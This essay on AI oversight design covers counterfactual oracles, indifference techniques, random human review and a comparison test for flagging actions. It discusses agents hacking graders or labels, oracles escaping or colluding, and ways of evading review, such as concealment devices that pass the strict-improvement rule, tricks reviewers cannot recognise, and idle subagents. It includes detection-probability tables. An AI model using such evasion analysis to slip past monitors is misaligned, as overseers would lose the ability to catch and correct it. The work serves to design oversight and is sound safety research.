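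The discussion then turned to whether training would produce a model that tries to minimize the real distance between its answer and the label, or one that tries to minimize the number the grader reports. The two behave identically until one gets a chance to hack the grader, so nobody can tell them apart by their behaviour in training. Dai noticed that even the first model might try to change the label. The design needs a model that acts as if it had no influence on the label, even if it does, and Dai called such a model "a rather unnatural kind of agent".

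A model might also care about later episodes. The commenter ofer gave the example of a training method that completely scrambles a model whenever it fails and leaves it unchanged when it succeeds. After enough training, the surviving model is likely to be one whose behaviour also leads to success in future episodes. Another commenter replied that most algorithms in use are known to optimize reward within each episode, at least roughly. A third commenter thought that a model could still come to care about later episodes, because simple agents may not stop caring at an episode boundary that only the training process imposes.

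In another discussion of the design, a commenter pointed out that an intelligent oracle would expect a nearly identical copy of itself to face a similar question soon. If it wanted the copy to succeed, it would still have a reason to escape. Someone replied that designers could give the oracle a goal that covers only the current question, though ensuring this may be difficult.

Rare feedback also makes training harder. At an erasure rate of 1%, the oracle receives a reward of zero in 99 of 100 episodes, however good its answer was. A learning algorithm could wrongly treat those zeros as information about the answers. Skipping the training update in those episodes is the simplest fix, but learning would still be slow.

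Several oracles can also undo each other's protection. If two companies run separate random draws, one oracle's answer may be public while the other's is hidden. The second oracle then trains on a world that the first has influenced, and a commenter suggested that the oracles could learn from each other to make manipulative predictions. The companies could prevent this by sharing one draw. Armstrong and O'Rourke similarly warn against asking a second oracle the same question after an erasure, because the first might predict the second's answer and its effects.

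### Assuming that an event will or won't happen

The comparison test involves working out what an agent would choose if there were no penalty. Random review gives an agent a reason to act as though any decision might be rated. Armstrong developed a technique that can be used for either, by making an agent act on an assumption it knows is probably false.

In one version, a signal that would switch on a second AI travels down a wire through a noisy gas. There is a tiny chance that the noise will replace the signal with random digits. The designer gives the first AI a utility that is constant unless this happens. If the event has probability $p$ and the AI can't influence it, the AI's expected utility is

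$$(1-p)\,C + p\,\mathbb{E}[u \mid \text{event}].$$

The AI's actions don't affect the first term, so the AI chooses the action that would be best if the event happens. It expects the second AI to switch on, but plans as though it won't.

*'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) proves that such an agent behaves exactly like one that believes the event is certain. Its example is a robot at a concert that gives wristbands to people old enough to drink and later serves drinks. Half the attendees are old enough, and the robot's guess from a person's appearance is right two thirds of the time. The robot earns 1 for serving someone with a wristband and loses 1 for asking for ID. After it decides whether to give each person a wristband, humans check 1% of attendees. If the robot was wrong, they correct the wristband and the robot loses 1.

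The robot's average reward per attendee depends on how seriously it takes those checks:

| Policy | Humans check 1% of attendees | Robot acts as if humans check everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Give everyone a wristband | 0.99 | 0 |
| Give wristbands only to people who look old enough | 0.50 | 0.17 |

With ordinary rewards, the robot gives everyone a wristband to sell more drinks. If its reward counts only when a human checks, it behaves as though every attendee will be checked and follows the honest policy, even though checks are no more frequent.

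The same device can supply the imagined unconstrained optimizer for a comparison test. Suppose a signal activates the penalty, and an agent's utility is constant unless noise destroys that signal. The agent then plans as though it had no penalty, which is how *Restrictions that are hard to hack* proposes to define the absence of a restriction. A designer would want to examine this agent's plan without letting the agent carry it out.

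An extremely unlikely event poses a problem because people might behave strangely if it happened. In *humans get different counterfactuals*, Armstrong considers an AI that should plan as though it will never be switched on. If the signal to switch it on failed against enormous odds, people might conclude that all their models were wrong, or just try the switch again. He suggests adding an earlier stage that blocks the signal 1% of the time, and making the two failures look identical to people. If the rare failure has a probability of one in a million, people who see the signal fail will be 99.99% sure that the ordinary 1% failure caused it, and can follow a plan they made for that case.

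Random review at a rate of 1% doesn't need such a disguise, because people expect to do it. Holtman's *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) instead describes an oracle that plans as though its answer will be erased and nobody will read it. The erasure happens only in the model the oracle uses for planning, so no real answer has to be erased.

### How often review would catch evasion

At a 1% review rate, the chance of reviewing at least one of 100 evasive actions is $1 - 0.99^{100}$, or about 63%. For 300 actions it is about 95%, but for a single action it is 1%.

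A reviewer may also look straight at an evasive action without recognizing it. If $s$ is the chance of recognition, the chance of catching at least one of $n$ evasive actions is

$$1 - (1 - ps)^n.$$

| Evasive actions | Reviewer always recognizes evasion | Recognizes it half the time | Recognizes it one time in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| 100 | 63% | 39% | 10% |
| 300 | 95% | 78% | 26% |

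These figures assume that each review is an independent chance to notice the evasion. If the agent repeats one trick, and there is a 50% chance that the reviewer can't recognize it at all, the chance of catching it within 300 uses is 48%, not 78%, and more reviews won't raise it above 50%.

Even a careful reviewer can find it difficult to recognize penalty evasion. A commenter on *Informed oversight*, which discusses how an overseer can judge a system's actions, points out that a system can justify a sudoku solution but has no short proof that a text contains no hidden message. An honest agent that buys electronic parts would have similar trouble proving to a suspicious reviewer that the parts are not for a concealment device.

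Dividing the work into smaller actions helps less than the formula suggests. If building the device takes 100 small actions, a reviewer has a 63% chance of seeing at least one. But that action may be cutting a sheet of steel, which looks the same whether the steel is for a device or a shelf. The reviewer would need to see what happened before and after it to tell which.

Random review suits work made up of many small, reversible decisions. Even in such work, a situation can deteriorate through thousands of small changes that reviewers don't understand. For a single irreversible action, a 1% chance of review is inadequate, and a rating given afterwards is too late to prevent the harm.

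A designer could try to make up for rare detection with a large punishment. William Saunders's *Improbable Oversight, An Attempt at Informed Oversight* proposes a negative reward inversely proportional to the chance of detection, following a principle of the philosopher Jeremy Bentham. In the first paperclip factory example, building the device and seizing the factory scores 0.51 more than working by hand. If the chance of review is 1% and the reviewer recognizes the device half the time, the chance of detection is 0.5%, so the punishment would have to exceed 103, on a scale where complete success at the goal is worth 1.

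With punishments that large, even rare mistakes by the reviewer can deter honest actions. Suppose the reviewer wrongly condemns 1% of the honest actions reviewed. Each honest action then carries an expected punishment of 0.01 × 0.01 × 103, or about 0.010. Making a paperclip by hand is worth only about 0.004 after its ordinary penalty, so the agent would do nothing.

If an agent's reward comes only from reviewed decisions, the larger punishment is unnecessary, because the review rate doesn't affect which action is best for the agent. But the agent then has no other reason to make paperclips, so the reviewers have to rate useful work as well as evasion.

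### Using the comparison test to choose what people review

A designer could also use the comparison test to choose which actions reviewers examine. A flag would put the action in a queue for a person to judge, instead of carrying a penalty of 1.01.

False alarms do much less harm when flagged actions go into a queue for later human review, because an honest agent can keep working in the meantime. A half-made paperclip and the concealment device would both enter the queue, but a reviewer who looks an hour later can see that one has become a paperclip and the other is a box that hides a factory.

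To see how much the ranking helps, suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions, 100 of them evasive, and people have time to review 100 actions. The test flags 1,920 honest actions. The next table shows how many evasive actions people would review on average if the test flags 80 of the evasive actions, and if it flags none of them.

| How people spend 100 reviews | Test flags 80 evasive actions | All 100 evasive actions pass the test |
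|---|---|---|
| At random among all actions | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| All on flagged actions | 4.0 | 0 |
| 80 on flagged actions, 20 on the rest | 3.25 | 0.25 |

When the test works, ranking finds up to four times as many evasive actions as random review for the same effort. The benefit depends on how accurately the program estimates attainable totals. With the 1% errors considered earlier, the test would flag 50% of concealment devices and 12% of handmade paperclips, so the queue would again contain about four times as many devices as a random sample of the same size. With 5% errors, it would flag 50% of the devices and 41% of the paperclips, and the queue would be hardly better than a random sample.

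Ranking also weakens Christiano's guarantee, because an agent that can calculate the test's verdict knows which of its actions people are more likely to review. If 80 reviews go to 2,000 flagged actions and 20 go to the other 8,000, the review rates are 4% and 0.25%. Designers can correct for this in training by weighting each rating by the inverse of its review rate, which is 25 for a flagged action and 400 for an unflagged one. This corrects the average but makes it depend heavily on the 20 ratings of unflagged actions.

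People still need to review some unflagged actions at random. A robot that has built a second robot as its subagent and now stands idle passes the test at every step, but a person reviewing one of those steps could ask what the second robot is doing.

Tricks that slightly help the goal are still the hardest to find. The concealment device that also makes a paperclip when pressed passes the strict-improvement rule, so it never enters the queue. Under the 80–20 split, a reviewer who recognizes such devices half the time has about one chance in 800 of catching it, compared with one in 200 if all reviews were chosen at random.
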